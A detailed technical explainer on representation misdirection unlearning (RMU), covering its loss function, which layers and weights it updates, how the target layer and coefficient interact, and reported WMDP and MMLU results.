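# Choosing the layer in representation misdirection unlearning (RMU), and what the choice does to later layers

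## How RMU works and which parts of the model it touches

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) is a fine-tuning method that makes a trained language model fail on chosen subjects while roughly preserving its other abilities. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) introduced it to remove knowledge useful for biological and cyber attacks. Machine unlearning grew out of privacy law and requests to delete personal records, and most earlier methods erased particular facts or training examples. RMU is meant to remove knowledge of whole domains, using a sample of text about the domain and no access to the test questions.

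The usual safeguard against misuse is to train a model to refuse dangerous requests. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the weights, and an attacker can still get it out with the right wording (a "jailbreak"). Li and colleagues wanted a method that would hold up after a successful jailbreak. They designed it for companies that keep their weights private and run unlearning as the last step before giving customers access to the model. That setting excludes attackers who can retrain the model afterwards. In a test of the method's first version, ordinary fine-tuning on the cybersecurity text restored the lost scores.

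RMU trains a model with a loss computed on its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. The loss does not depend on the words the model outputs.

### The residual stream and the layers that write to it

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Zephyr-7B, the chat model of about 7 billion parameters used in most RMU experiments, each vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it, and the number of entries stays the same throughout. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and each token position has its own. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the model picks its next token from those with high scores.

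Every layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network (MLP). Attention moves information between positions, so the vector at "virus" can include information from "influenza" a few words earlier. The MLP processes each position separately. It uses its input matrices to compute the activity of its neurons (14,336 per layer in Zephyr-7B) from the incoming vector, then multiplies those activities by its output matrix to produce a vector of 4,096 entries, which is added to the stream. Each neuron has one column in the output matrix, and when the neuron is active it adds that column to the stream, scaled by its activity. Editing only that column changes what the neuron adds to the stream but not how it responds to inputs.

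RMU changes both the direction and the length of activations on the text that the model should forget. Here, an activation is the residual-stream vector at the output of a layer. Its length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so the vector (3, 4) has norm 5. Researchers compare the directions of two vectors using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

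### The loss, term by term

Training needs two copies of the model. One stays frozen as a reference, and the other receives the updates. It also needs two bodies of text, the forget set and the retain set. The person running the method picks a target layer ℓ, and the loss depends only on activations at the output of that layer. Li and colleagues define the forget term as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\cdot\mathbf{u}\rVert_2^2\right]$$

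Here x_f is a passage from the forget set, L_f is its length in tokens, and M_updated(t) is the activation of token t at layer ℓ in the copy of the model being trained. The program draws the unit vector u at random before training starts and keeps it fixed throughout. The coefficient c sets the length of the target vector c·u.

For a single activation h, the penalty expands to ‖h‖² − 2c(h·u) + c². It falls as the component of h along u grows toward c and as the component at right angles to u shrinks. Every token in every forget passage has the same target, so the name of a toxin and the comma after it should end up as the same vector. If training brought the forget term to zero, the output of layer ℓ on those passages would contain no information about the token at a position or the tokens before it. Real runs stop short of zero, though sometimes only slightly. *On Effects of Steering Latent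 Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) bases its theory of RMU on the idealised case, where each forget activation equals c·u plus a small random error.

This formula doesn't include correct or incorrect answers, so RMU never trains the model to give a wrong reply. Any errors in the output are a side effect of the changes at layer ℓ. Li and colleagues justify the design with experiments in which early-layer activations with larger norms on hazardous text were hard for later layers to process.

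The retain term holds the rest of the model's behaviour in place:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

This is the average squared distance between the two copies' activations on retain text, again at layer ℓ. The full loss adds the two with a weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\cdot\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

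The retain weight α is large, 1,200 for Zephyr-7B, where c is 6.5. A forget activation 6.5 away from its target adds about 42 to the loss, and a retain activation adds as much once it has drifted less than 0.2 from its original position. The loss therefore allows large changes to activations on forget text but only very small ones on retain text.

### One training step

Dang and colleagues reran RMU on Zephyr-7B, and this example uses their published settings. At each step, the program draws a batch of four passages from the forget set, each cut to at most 512 tokens for biology or 768 for cybersecurity, and a batch from the retain set. It runs the forget passages through the updated copy and averages the squared distance between c·u and the activations at the output of layer ℓ. It then runs the retain passages through both copies and averages the squared distance between the two sets of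 activations. The loss is the forget average plus α times the retain average. Backpropagation computes how each trainable weight affects the loss, and the optimiser (AdamW, with a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁵) adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it.

RMU updates only the MLPs of layers ℓ−2, ℓ−1 and ℓ. When the model should forget two subjects, biology and cybersecurity, the steps alternate between them, starting with biology.

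At the first step the two copies of the model are identical, so the retain term and its gradient are zero and only the forget term moves the weights. The retain term starts to counteract it only after the copies differ. The run is short, with 500 updates of four forget passages each, or about 2,000 passages in total. The change is also abrupt. When Li and colleagues tracked activation norms on forget text in the larger model Yi-34B, the norms rose sharply after about 200 steps.

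RMU computes its loss at layer ℓ, so it does not train the layers above, and their weights stay the same as in the original model. The model fails on forget text because these unchanged layers receive inputs unlike any in their original training.

### What goes into the forget set and the retain set

For biology, Li and colleagues built the forget set from the PubMed papers they had used as sources for their test questions. For cybersecurity, they searched GitHub with keywords such as "firmware extraction" and "network tunneling". They then had the language model Mixtral-8x7B rate each passage from 0 to 10 for offensive technical content, and kept those that scored 9 or more.

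They also assembled matching retain sets from general biology papers that avoided the forbidden topics and GitHub text on topics such as databases and operating systems, but used neither. RMU's retain set is Wikitext, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, because the method worked better when the retain text differed clearly in content from the forget text. They attribute this to the model relearning what it is losing from closely related retain text. The loss function makes this plausible. A harmless paper about viral replication shares much of its vocabulary with a harmful one, so the two would produce similar activations in the early layers. The forget term would push those activations toward c·u, while the retain term, with its weight of 1,200, would hold them near their original values.

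Wikitext avoids the conflict but does little to protect subjects that border on the forbidden ones. After RMU, Zephyr-7B's score on a general virology test fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about what random guessing would score, and its score on college biology fell from 68.1% to 63.2%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that using Wikitext as the retain set doesn't allow precise control over which knowledge RMU preserves, and they released the unused retain sets for others to try.

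### From a "novice" direction to a random one

When the paper first appeared in March 2024, the method was called CUT, which DailyAI's *WMDP measures and reduces LLM malicious use with unlearning* (2024) expands as "Contrastive Unlearn Tuning". Instead of a random vector, CUT used a steering vector, a direction in activation space that researchers associate with some behaviour and use to push a model toward it. CUT's target behaviour was ignorance. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter item *Measuring and Reducing Hazardous Knowledge in LLMs* described the method as retraining models to behave like novices in the domains of concern.

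Li and colleagues abandoned that account after further experiments. They concluded that the method's performance came from the larger norm of the activations, and that the "novice-like direction" made no notable contribution. They replaced the steering vector with a random one of the same length, found the same performance, and renamed the simpler method RMU. The appendix that reports this change is a single paragraph without figures, so readers cannot tell from it how close the match was. Some of the paper's plots, including its hyperparameter search on Zephyr-7B, still come from the CUT version.

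"Random" needs a qualification here. The natural reading is that u could point anywhere, with all directions equally likely. But the entries of u come from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, before the program rescales the vector to length 1, so every entry is positive. Take two such vectors x and y, drawn independently, each with d entries. An entry has mean 1/2 and mean square 1/3. The product of two independent entries therefore averages 1/4, and for large d

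$$\cos(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y}) = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i y_i^2}} \approx \frac{d/4}{d/3} = 0.75$$

Rescaling the vectors to length 1 does not change the cosine between them. At a width of 4,096, the cosine between two randomly drawn vectors is about 0.75, an angle of about 41 degrees, and it varies little from draw to draw (the standard deviation is about 0.005). If the entries were drawn symmetrically around zero, the two vectors would be almost at right angles, with a cosine within a few hundredths of 0.

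RMU's target vectors cluster around the vector whose entries are all equal. By the same sum, the cosine between u and that vector is (d/2)/(√d·√(d/3)), or about 0.87, which is an angle of 30 degrees. Three quarters of the squared length of any RMU target vector therefore lies along this fixed direction.

Because RMU's random vectors are all positive, runs with different random seeds resemble one another more than the word "random" suggests, and agreement between them is weak evidence of what would happen with a target that pointed in a very different direction. In the move from CUT to RMU, a steering vector and an all-positive random vector of the same length did equally well. This is good evidence that the novice idea was unnecessary, but it does not establish that every direction would work, as people sometimes conclude.

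### The results of 2024

Li and colleagues measured forgetting with a benchmark they built, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Experts wrote the questions to test knowledge that is a precursor to dangerous information or closely related to it, and removed anything sensitive before publication. To check that the public questions were a good proxy, Li and colleagues also tested Zephyr-7B on 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive. The model scored about the same on these as on the public set, both before and after unlearning.

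The tests of what the model should keep are MMLU, an older multiple-choice test covering school and university subjects from law to physics, and MT-Bench, which grades replies in conversation. On both WMDP and MMLU, the model's answer is whichever of the letters A to D has the highest logit, and guessing scores 25%.

| Model | | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | original | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 | 7.33 |
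| | after RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 | 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | original | 75.3 | 49.7 | 72.6 | 7.65 |
| | after RMU | 30.7 | 29.0 | 70.6 | 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | original | 74.8 | 52.0 | 68.2 | 8.30 |
| | after RMU | 34.0 | 30.8 | 67.1 | 8.17 |

RMU removed 79% to 89% of each model's score above the 25% chance level on the two WMDP subjects, and lowered MMLU by one or two points. Of the three older methods that Li and colleagues ran on Zephyr-7B for comparison, SCRUB came closest to RMU on biology, but it lowered the score only to 43.8% and lost about seven points on MMLU. RMU was not meant to remove chemistry knowledge, and Zephyr-7B scored 45.8% on chemistry before and after.

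Scores after RMU are near chance but still above it. Random guessing on 1,273 questions would score within about 1.2 points of 25% two times out of three, and the 31.2% score is about five standard errors above 25%. Dang and colleagues ran RMU on Zephyr-7B with the same target layer and got 28.8% on both WMDP subjects and 56.8% on MMLU. These results are close enough to count as a reproduction, and the differences give an idea of how much scores vary between two careful runs of the same method.

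These results come from open models that newer ones have overtaken, and they do not show what happened to the knowledge. Li and colleagues wrote that, because they changed only three layers, RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". *SoK*, a later survey of the field by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), groups RMU with methods that suppress a model's behaviour rather than those meant to remove the underlying knowledge.

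### What "layer 7" means

The Center for AI Safety publicly released the unlearned Zephyr-7B, and many later analyses start from that model. Its target layer is ℓ = 7, which is the eighth of the model's 32 layers because the code counts from zero. The loss applies to the residual stream activation as it leaves layer 7. This activation is also the input to layer 8.

Some analysis tools record the stream at the start of each layer, so they label the output of layer 7 as 8. The Hugging Face Transformers library also puts this output at entry 8 in its list of hidden states, because entry 0 is the token embedding. Entry 7 is the output of layer 6. That vector may already show some disturbance, because layers 5 and 6 are updated along with layer 7, but it is not the one that the loss drove toward c·u. A paper that gives ℓ = 8 for Zephyr-7B may well have used the same layer as a paper that gives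 ℓ = 7.

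## Choosing which weights to update

RMU users choose an update window, the set of layers whose weights training may change, as well as the target layer ℓ. Most keep the default window of ℓ−2, ℓ−1 and ℓ. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), which compares RMU with a newer method called PINT, reports that the reference code updates only the MLP output matrices in those layers. For Zephyr-7B with ℓ = 7, these are three matrices with about 176 million weights in total, or 2.4% of the model.

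### Which weights the loss can reach

The layers above ℓ get no gradient because the loss does not depend on them, so unfreezing layers 8 to 31 in Zephyr-7B would have no effect. The token embedding and layers 0 to 7 all affect the loss, so training could update any of them. The default leaves out layers 0 to 4 to save memory. Li and colleagues found that updating three layers was enough, which let them run the method on larger models.

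AdamW needs memory for a gradient and two running averages for each weight it trains. In 16-bit numbers, this takes about 1 GB for the three output matrices, compared with about 11 GB for the embedding and all of layers 0 to 7. Backpropagation can also stop at layer 5, so the program does not have to store intermediate results from the layers below.

The retain term constrains only the output of ℓ, so training may change what layers 5 and 6 write on retain text as long as layer 7 cancels the difference. Updating a wider window of layers leaves more room for this compensation and gives the optimiser more neurons to work with.

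### The gradient for one output matrix

Take a single token position. Let **r** be the residual stream just before the MLP of layer ℓ adds its output, **a** the list of that layer's neuron activities, and W the output matrix. The activation at the output of the layer is then **h** = **r** + W**a**, and the gradient of the forget penalty with respect to W is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial W}\,\lVert \mathbf{r} + W\mathbf{a} - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert_2^2 \;=\; 2\,(\mathbf{h} - c\,\mathbf{u})\,\mathbf{a}^{\top}$$

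The gradient for column j of W, which holds neuron j's output weights, is 2a_j(**h** − c**u**), where a_j is the neuron's activity and **h** − c**u** is the activation error. Gradient descent therefore moves the column in the direction of c**u** − **h**, by an amount proportional to a_j. If the activity is zero, the column doesn't change. Neurons in Zephyr-7B can also have negative activity, in which case the column moves the opposite way, but the neuron's contribution to the residual stream still shifts toward the target.

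The retain term's gradient has the same form, 2α(**h** − **h**⁰)**a**ᵀ, where **h**⁰ is the frozen copy's activation for the same retain token.

If training changed only the matrix at layer ℓ, then **r** and **a** would never change, and the loss would be an ordinary least-squares problem in W. Training layers ℓ−1 and ℓ−2 as well complicates this, because the error must pass back through the layers above them before it multiplies their neuron activities. Attention moves information between positions, so an error at one token can also change what the model writes at earlier ones. Part of the error still arrives unaltered, because each layer adds to the stream rather than replacing it.

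AdamW divides each entry's gradient by a running measure of that entry's recent gradient size, so on the first step every entry with a nonzero gradient moves by about the learning rate, 5×10⁻⁵. Over 500 steps, an entry can move by roughly 0.025, and a whole column can change by a vector of length about 1.6. A shift of 6.5 along **u** therefore has to come from many neurons, or from a few with high activity.

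### Two neurons, and what α does to each

Suppose that the layer has only two neurons. Neuron A has activity 1 on forget text and 0 on retain text. Neuron B has activity 1 on both. To keep the arithmetic short, follow only the component along **u**, let forget activations start at 0 on it, and write x and y for how far the columns of A and B have moved. With Zephyr-7B's settings the loss is

$$(x + y - 6.5)^2 + 1200\,y^2$$

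At the first step both columns have the same gradient, −13, so under plain gradient descent they move together. The retain term, weighted by α, then starts to pull back the column of B, the shared neuron. B stalls after moving about 0.005, where this pull balances the forget term's push, while A keeps moving. As x approaches 6.5, the push fades and B returns to where it began. At the minimum, the column of A, the forget-only neuron, has moved the full 6.5 toward **u**.

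Most real neurons fall somewhere between A and B. For a neuron on its own, with activity 1 on forget text and ρ on retain text, the loss is lowest when its column has moved by c/(1 + αρ²). The table shows this movement as a share of the full distance. The table's second column uses α = 8, the ratio of the retain coefficient to the forget coefficient in the MMLU runs of *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025).

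| Activity on retain text, relative to forget text (ρ) | Share of full shift, α = 1,200 | Share of full shift, α = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 89% | 99.9% |
| 0.03 | 48% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 8% | 93% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 58% |
| 1 | 0.08% | 11% |

So α acts as a selectivity threshold. A neuron that is a tenth as active on Wikipedia text as on forget text hardly moves when α is 1,200, but moves almost all the way when α is 8.

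In a full layer, RMU has more options than in the example. It can also alter neurons that are active on both forget and retain text, as long as the changes cancel on the retain set. Suppose two such neurons have activities (1, 1) on forget text and (2, 1) on retain text. Moving the first neuron's column by −6.5 and the second's by +13 gives a total shift of 6.5 on forget text and 0 on retain text. A layer with 14,336 neurons has many such combinations.

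The effects of the weight changes need to cancel only on Wikitext. The retain term does not protect a neuron that is silent on Wikitext but active on computer code or in conversation, so that neuron may lose its old function when training changes its column. Later experiments on RMU models test this hypothesis directly.

### The evidence behind the default

There is little published support for the default. Li and colleagues say that computing the loss at ℓ and updating three layers was "sufficient" in practice, which leaves open whether updating one layer would have worked as well or updating eight would have caused more forgetting. They describe a hyperparameter search over ℓ (from the third layer to the last), the number of updates (150, 300 or 500), α and c, but list no alternative window widths or weight types.

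They restrict training to MLPs because "those encode knowledge in the model", but give no experiment to support this. The reason is weaker than it looks, because RMU's loss doesn't require erasing facts stored in layers 5 to 7. Training only has to produce a large fixed vector at the output of layer 7, and the MLP output matrix can write that vector whatever facts the layer holds. Attention also has an output matrix that writes to the stream and could in principle produce the same shift. The better argument for the MLP output matrix comes from the gradient. At layer ℓ, the matrix enters the loss linearly and has a separate column for each neuron, so training can pick out the neurons that respond to forget text.

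Later descriptions of the method are sometimes inconsistent about which weights it changes. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) lists attention matrices, the first linear layer of the MLP and normalisation parameters, but its stated setting selects only parameter index 6. The reference code treats this index as a position, counted from zero, in the layer's list of weights. In Zephyr-7B, that list contains four attention matrices, three MLP matrices and two normalisation vectors, in that order, so index 6 is the MLP output matrix. Qwen2.5 models also have bias vectors on three of their attention matrices, so index 6 is the attention output matrix. Printing the names of the selected weights before training would catch this difference when the code is used with another model family.

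Layer sweeps do not show which layers are best to update, because they move the updated layers along with the target layer. When Dang and colleagues tried every ℓ from 3 to 31 in Zephyr-7B, they updated ℓ, ℓ−1 and ℓ−2 each time. Dosajh and Sanghi (2025), in *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, tested Adaptive RMU, the variant that scales the target vector to the original activation, with all 14 windows of three consecutive layers in a 16-layer model. In both studies, changing ℓ from 7 to 12 also moves the edits from layers 5–7 to layers 10–12. A difference in scores could come from where the loss applies, from which layers training changes, or from both.

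### Settings in work from 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers treat the target layer and the window as separate settings but seldom vary them independently. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* lists an "activation layer" and "layers fine-tuned" separately, and uses 7 for the first and 5, 6, 7 for the second throughout. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) ran a grid of 72 combinations, covering three values of α, three of c, two run lengths and four random seeds for sampling the forget set, all with layers 5 to 7. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), the search on Llama-3-8B covered α, the learning rate and seven values of c from 5 to 1,000, and left the settings it does not mention at their defaults. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, did vary the target layer (6, 11 or 16), but its 27 RMU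 configurations include no window setting.

When the window changes, it usually still covers the target layer and the two layers before it. On TOFU, a benchmark in which models must forget invented people, *Forget What Comes Next* put the target at layers 6, 11 and 15 and updated layers 4–6, 9–11 and 13–15 respectively. On its data-poisoning task, it let RMU update every parameter except the output layer. With the loss at layer 7, the layer it otherwise uses, this amounts to training the embedding and layers 0–7.

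*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) computed the loss at layer 11 and updated layers 5 to 11, seven layers instead of three, with c = 6.5 to remove Korean from a model that also knew English and c = 6 to remove multiplication and division. These values came from a manual search. They show that RMU can run with a wide window, but without a three-layer run for comparison, we can tell little about what the four extra layers contributed.

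*Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) seems to update even more layers. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, it searched over a "number of layers k" between 8 and 32 and chose 32 for both forget sets. That could mean updating the whole model or placing the target at the last layer. The list of settings does not distinguish the two, so the result is hard to use as evidence about how many layers to update.

*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (Hager, Zeng and Andrews, 2026) separates these choices most fully, tuning the target layer, the updated layers, the parameter subset and the coefficient independently. Hager and colleagues wanted to make a model less sure of easy answers so that they could train an uncertainty detector on it. In a trial on Llama-3.2-3B, RMU reduced the detector's calibration error from 0.230 to 0.172, while gradient ascent on the forget set reduced it to 0.077,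 and they continued with gradient ascent. For the RMU run, they report a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁵ but none of the layer choices.

Direct evidence on how many layers to update comes from a loss other than RMU's. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) tried to reduce toxic output with a loss that pushes activations at several layers to be orthogonal to a direction that a classifier associates with toxicity. On Llama3.1-8B, they updated between one and nine layers and also varied which ones. Updating one or two layers left toxicity near its original level, and updating three or more reduced it further on average, though not steadily. Results varied widely between groups of the same size, so the choice of layers mattered nearly as much as the number.

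It is doubtful that this result supports RMU's choice of three layers. In their method, each additional layer appears to add its own loss term, so a wider intervention also has more targets, whereas RMU has one target however many layers it updates. They also found that an RMU-like loss worked poorly on toxicity, which they think is spread across layers, unlike factual knowledge.

### What to vary first

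Someone tuning RMU on a new model should tune ℓ and c first, then α, keeping the window at three layers. A poor first run is weak evidence against the window, because a window that looks useless at one value of c may work at another. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) found that most RMU settings on Llama-3 8B either left the model unaffected or seriously damaged its general ability.

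Logging the forget and retain terms separately helps diagnose problems. If the forget term hardly falls while the retain term stays close to zero, the likely causes are a badly chosen c, too low a learning rate or too short a run. If the forget term stays high and the retain term rises with it, the forget and retain texts are probably activating the same neurons in the same proportions. A wider window then justifies its extra memory use, because it adds neurons that might distinguish the two. This advice follows from the gradient, but no published experiment supports it.

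No published study appears to compare RMU with windows of one, three and all available layers while keeping ℓ and the model fixed and retuning c and α for each window. There also seems to be none that tests a window a few layers below ℓ, or that trains attention output matrices instead of the MLP ones. The width comparison matters most for security. Li and colleagues suspected that editing only three layers hides knowledge more than it removes it. If they were right, the knowledge should be harder to restore by fine-tuning in a model edited across layers 0 to 7.

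## Setting the target layer and the coefficient together

The effect of the coefficient c depends on the target layer ℓ, because the activations that training has to move onto the target vector differ in length from layer to layer. A value of c that produces strong forgetting at one layer can leave the model almost unchanged at another.

### The original choices

Li and colleagues searched every target layer from the third to the last and settled on these values:

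| Model | Layers | ℓ | Depth of ℓ | c | α | c/α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 32 | 7 | 25% | 6.5 | 1,200 | 0.005 |
| Yi-34B | 60 | 15 | 27% | 300 | 350 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 7 | 25% | 300 | 1,600 | 0.19 |

In all three models, the loss applies about a quarter of the way up. Later users have often copied the layer number instead of the fraction. *Forget What Comes Next* keeps ℓ = 7 as its default on every benchmark, including one that uses Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, so layer 7 is nearly halfway up.

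The coefficients vary much more. Zephyr-7B and Mixtral-8x7B have the same number of layers and the same ℓ, yet c is 46 times larger in Mixtral. The last column of the table shows roughly how far a neuron that is equally active on both kinds of text can shift the retain activations before the retain term's pull cancels the forget term's push. In the two-neuron example, this limit was the 0.005 at which neuron B stalled. It is more than 150 times larger in Yi-34B than in Zephyr-7B.

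Li and colleagues do not list the candidate values of c or α, so their preference for early layers could reflect either the layers or the coefficients paired with them.

### A sweep with the coefficient fixed at 6.5

Dang and colleagues ran the experiment that shows the interaction most clearly. They varied ℓ from layer 3 to layer 31 in Zephyr-7B while keeping c at 6.5. RMU lowered the WMDP scores when ℓ was between 3 and 10 but had little effect from 11 to 31.

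They explain this by the length of the activations, which grows with depth. In the early layers, activations on forget text start out shorter than 6.5. During training their length rises quickly toward 6.5, and the forget term falls toward its minimum. In the middle and later layers, the activations are already longer than 6.5 before training. Their length stays the same, and the forget term does not converge. Dang and colleagues conclude that RMU works when c is larger than the length of the forget activations. They also measured how sensitive each layer is to added noise, and the result also suggests that deeper layers need a larger c.

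Larger values of c lowered WMDP accuracy further, but also caused a significant drop on MMLU. With ℓ = 7, they also aligned the forget activations more closely with **u**, until most of the cosines were near 1. So damage to general ability sets an upper limit on c, and the activations set a lower limit, which rises with depth.

### A short activation and a long one

Write p for the component of an activation **h** along **u**, and q for the length of the remainder at right angles to it. The forget term for one token is then

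$$\lVert \mathbf{h} - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert_2^2 = (p - c)^2 + q^2$$

Only the first part contains c. Training can reduce the loss most easily by adding the same vector, c**u**, to every forget activation, which removes the first part and leaves the remainder unchanged.

The numbers below are illustrative, chosen for easy arithmetic. Both activations start at right angles to **u** (p = 0), and c is 6.5.

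| | Short activation (length 3) | Long activation (length 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before training | 51 | 942 |
| Loss after adding 6.5 along **u** | 9 | 900 |
| Share of the loss removed | 82% | 4% |
| Length afterwards | 7.2 | 30.7 |
| Cosine with **u** afterwards | 0.91 | 0.21 |

The same push turns the short activation almost completely toward **u**, so later layers receive a vector unlike the original. The long activation barely changes direction, and later layers receive a vector close to the original.

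The long activation's length changes by only 2%, even though training has added the full amount set by c. The flat length curves that Dang and colleagues found in later layers therefore don't show whether the activations moved along **u**, but plotting p for those layers would.

The short activation also shows a limit of the cosine measurements. Its cosine with **u** reaches 0.91 even though its remainder is intact, and would reach 0.995 with c = 30. A cosine near 1 means that the **u** component is much longer than the rest of the vector, which may still be intact.

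*Forget What Comes Next* splits the loss in a related way, over a whole batch of tokens, into the squared distance between the batch's mean activation and c**u** and the spread of the individual activations around their mean. Adding the same vector to every activation changes the mean but not the spread. When activations are long and differ from token to token, most of the loss is spread, which does not depend on c.

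### Why the long activation does not simply shrink

The rule that c must exceed the activation length is an empirical observation about training. The loss has the same minimum, at c**u**, whatever the activation's initial length. In the example, the gradient on the long activation is about four times as strong as on the short one, and mostly pushes the activation toward zero. Training could in principle shrink the long vector and then turn it toward **u**. Dang and colleagues do not explain why this does not happen, and the reasons below are inferred from the loss and the size of the weight updates.

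The most likely reason is that shrinking the activations requires a different change for every token. In the activation error **h** − c**u**, the c**u** part is the same for all tokens, so over many batches it keeps moving a neuron's output column in one direction. The **h** part differs between tokens, and much of it averages out. AdamW's rescaling makes this worse, because gradient entries whose sign keeps changing produce little net movement. The common part dominates the gradient when c is much larger than the activations, and the varying part dominates when c is much smaller.

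The retain term probably makes shrinking activations even harder. To shrink an activation, the MLPs must write the opposite of what the residual stream already contains. Much of that content, such as grammar and common words, is likely to be present on the Wikipedia retain text too, so cancelling it on forget text would also cancel it on retain text, which the retain term penalizes heavily at α = 1,200. Pushing along **u**, by contrast, needs only neurons that respond to the forget topic.

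The short run limits how far each weight can move, but this is probably not a third obstacle. With the same learning rate, number of steps and α, Adaptive RMU lowers the scores at layers above 10, using targets several times longer than the activations. The run is evidently long enough to write a large vector in one fixed direction, so the need for token-by-token cancellation is the better explanation.

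*Temper-Then-Tilt* may be a counterexample. Its search chose c = 1, the lowest value allowed. If its ambiguous layer setting of 32 was the target layer, c must have been far below the activation length there. But the chosen retain weights were only 1 and 0.1, which would leave activations much freer to shrink. One could test this directly by running RMU on Zephyr-7B at layer 20 with c = 6.5 and α near 1, and logging the activation lengths. If the retain term prevents shrinking, lengths should fall on both forget and retain text in this run.

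### Adaptive RMU

Dang and colleagues' remedy is to set the target's length from the activation itself. Adaptive RMU replaces the fixed c with a factor β times the length of the original activation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adaptive}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\left\lVert \mathbf{h}(x_f) - \beta\,\lVert \mathbf{h}^0(x_f)\rVert\,\mathbf{u}\right\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r}\left\lVert \mathbf{h}(x_r) - \mathbf{h}^0(x_r)\right\rVert_2^2$$

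**h**⁰ is again the frozen copy's activation. Because that copy never changes, the program can compute each length once and store it, so the variant takes no more computation than RMU. Any β above 1 makes the target longer than the original activation at every layer.

A copied value of β can give a different target if the new code measures activation length differently from the original. Dang and colleagues define **h**(x) as the average of a passage's token activations. This average vector is shorter than the activations' average length unless they all point the same way. For example, two activations of length 30 at right angles average to a vector of length about 21, so β = 5 applied to the average gives about the same target as β = 3.5 applied to the individual tokens.

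They tried β at 2, 3, 5 and 10 and report results for 5. With ℓ = 7 on Zephyr-7B, and Wikitext as the retain set, the scores were:

| | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7 | 43.5 | 58.1 |
| RMU, c = 6.5 | 28.8 | 28.8 | 56.8 |
| Adaptive RMU, β = 5 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 55.0 |

Adaptive RMU brings both WMDP scores within the range of random guessing, but it loses 3.1 points on MMLU, compared with 1.3 for RMU. This is weak evidence on whether adapting the length helps at layer 7. If forget activations there are longer than 1.3, then five times their length is more than 6.5, so Adaptive RMU also uses a longer target than RMU. Dang and colleagues had already found that a larger c in ordinary RMU lowers both WMDP and MMLU. A fair test would compare Adaptive RMU with RMU at a retuned c.

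In the layer sweep, averaged over target layers 3 to 10, Adaptive RMU scored 13.1 points lower than RMU on WMDP-Bio and 3.6 points lower on WMDP-Cyber. Over layers 11 to 31, the average differences were 15.6 and 9.6 points.

These averages also qualify the claim that RMU works from layer 3 to layer 10. A model that has lost the knowledge scores about 25%, so for a 13.1-point improvement to be possible, RMU's average biology score over those eight layers must have been about 38% or higher, well above the 28.8% at layer 7. RMU must have worked much less well at some early layers than at others, even with activations shorter than c.

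If RMU left the biology score near its original 63.7% in the later layers, Adaptive RMU brought the average there down to about 48%. That is a real improvement, but still far from 25%. Unlearning may have worked well at some of these layers and hardly at all at others, which per-layer results on other models can help to check.

### What a fixed-coefficient sweep measures

In the sweep with c fixed at 6.5, the activations grow longer as ℓ rises, so the ratio of c to their length falls from above 1 in the early layers to below 1 in the later ones. The sweep therefore shows only that RMU fails from layer 11 onward when c = 6.5. If activation length is the cause, failure should start at a later layer with c = 20 and at an earlier one with c = 3.

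Adaptive RMU holds the ratio constant, so its sweep comes closer to isolating the effect of depth. It does better than RMU in layers 11 to 31, so the ratio accounts for part of RMU's failure there. The remaining shortfall suggests that depth also matters, although β = 5 and α = 1,200 may simply suit deep layers poorly. The update window also moves with ℓ in both sweeps.

Adaptive RMU saves tuning effort over RMU to the extent that one value of β works across layers, so that a user can sweep ℓ without repeating the sweep for each β. Dang and colleagues argue that RMU needs a search over every pair of c and ℓ, whereas Adaptive RMU needs only a search over β for a given layer. But for a given layer, RMU also needs only a search over c. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that they still chose β by hand.

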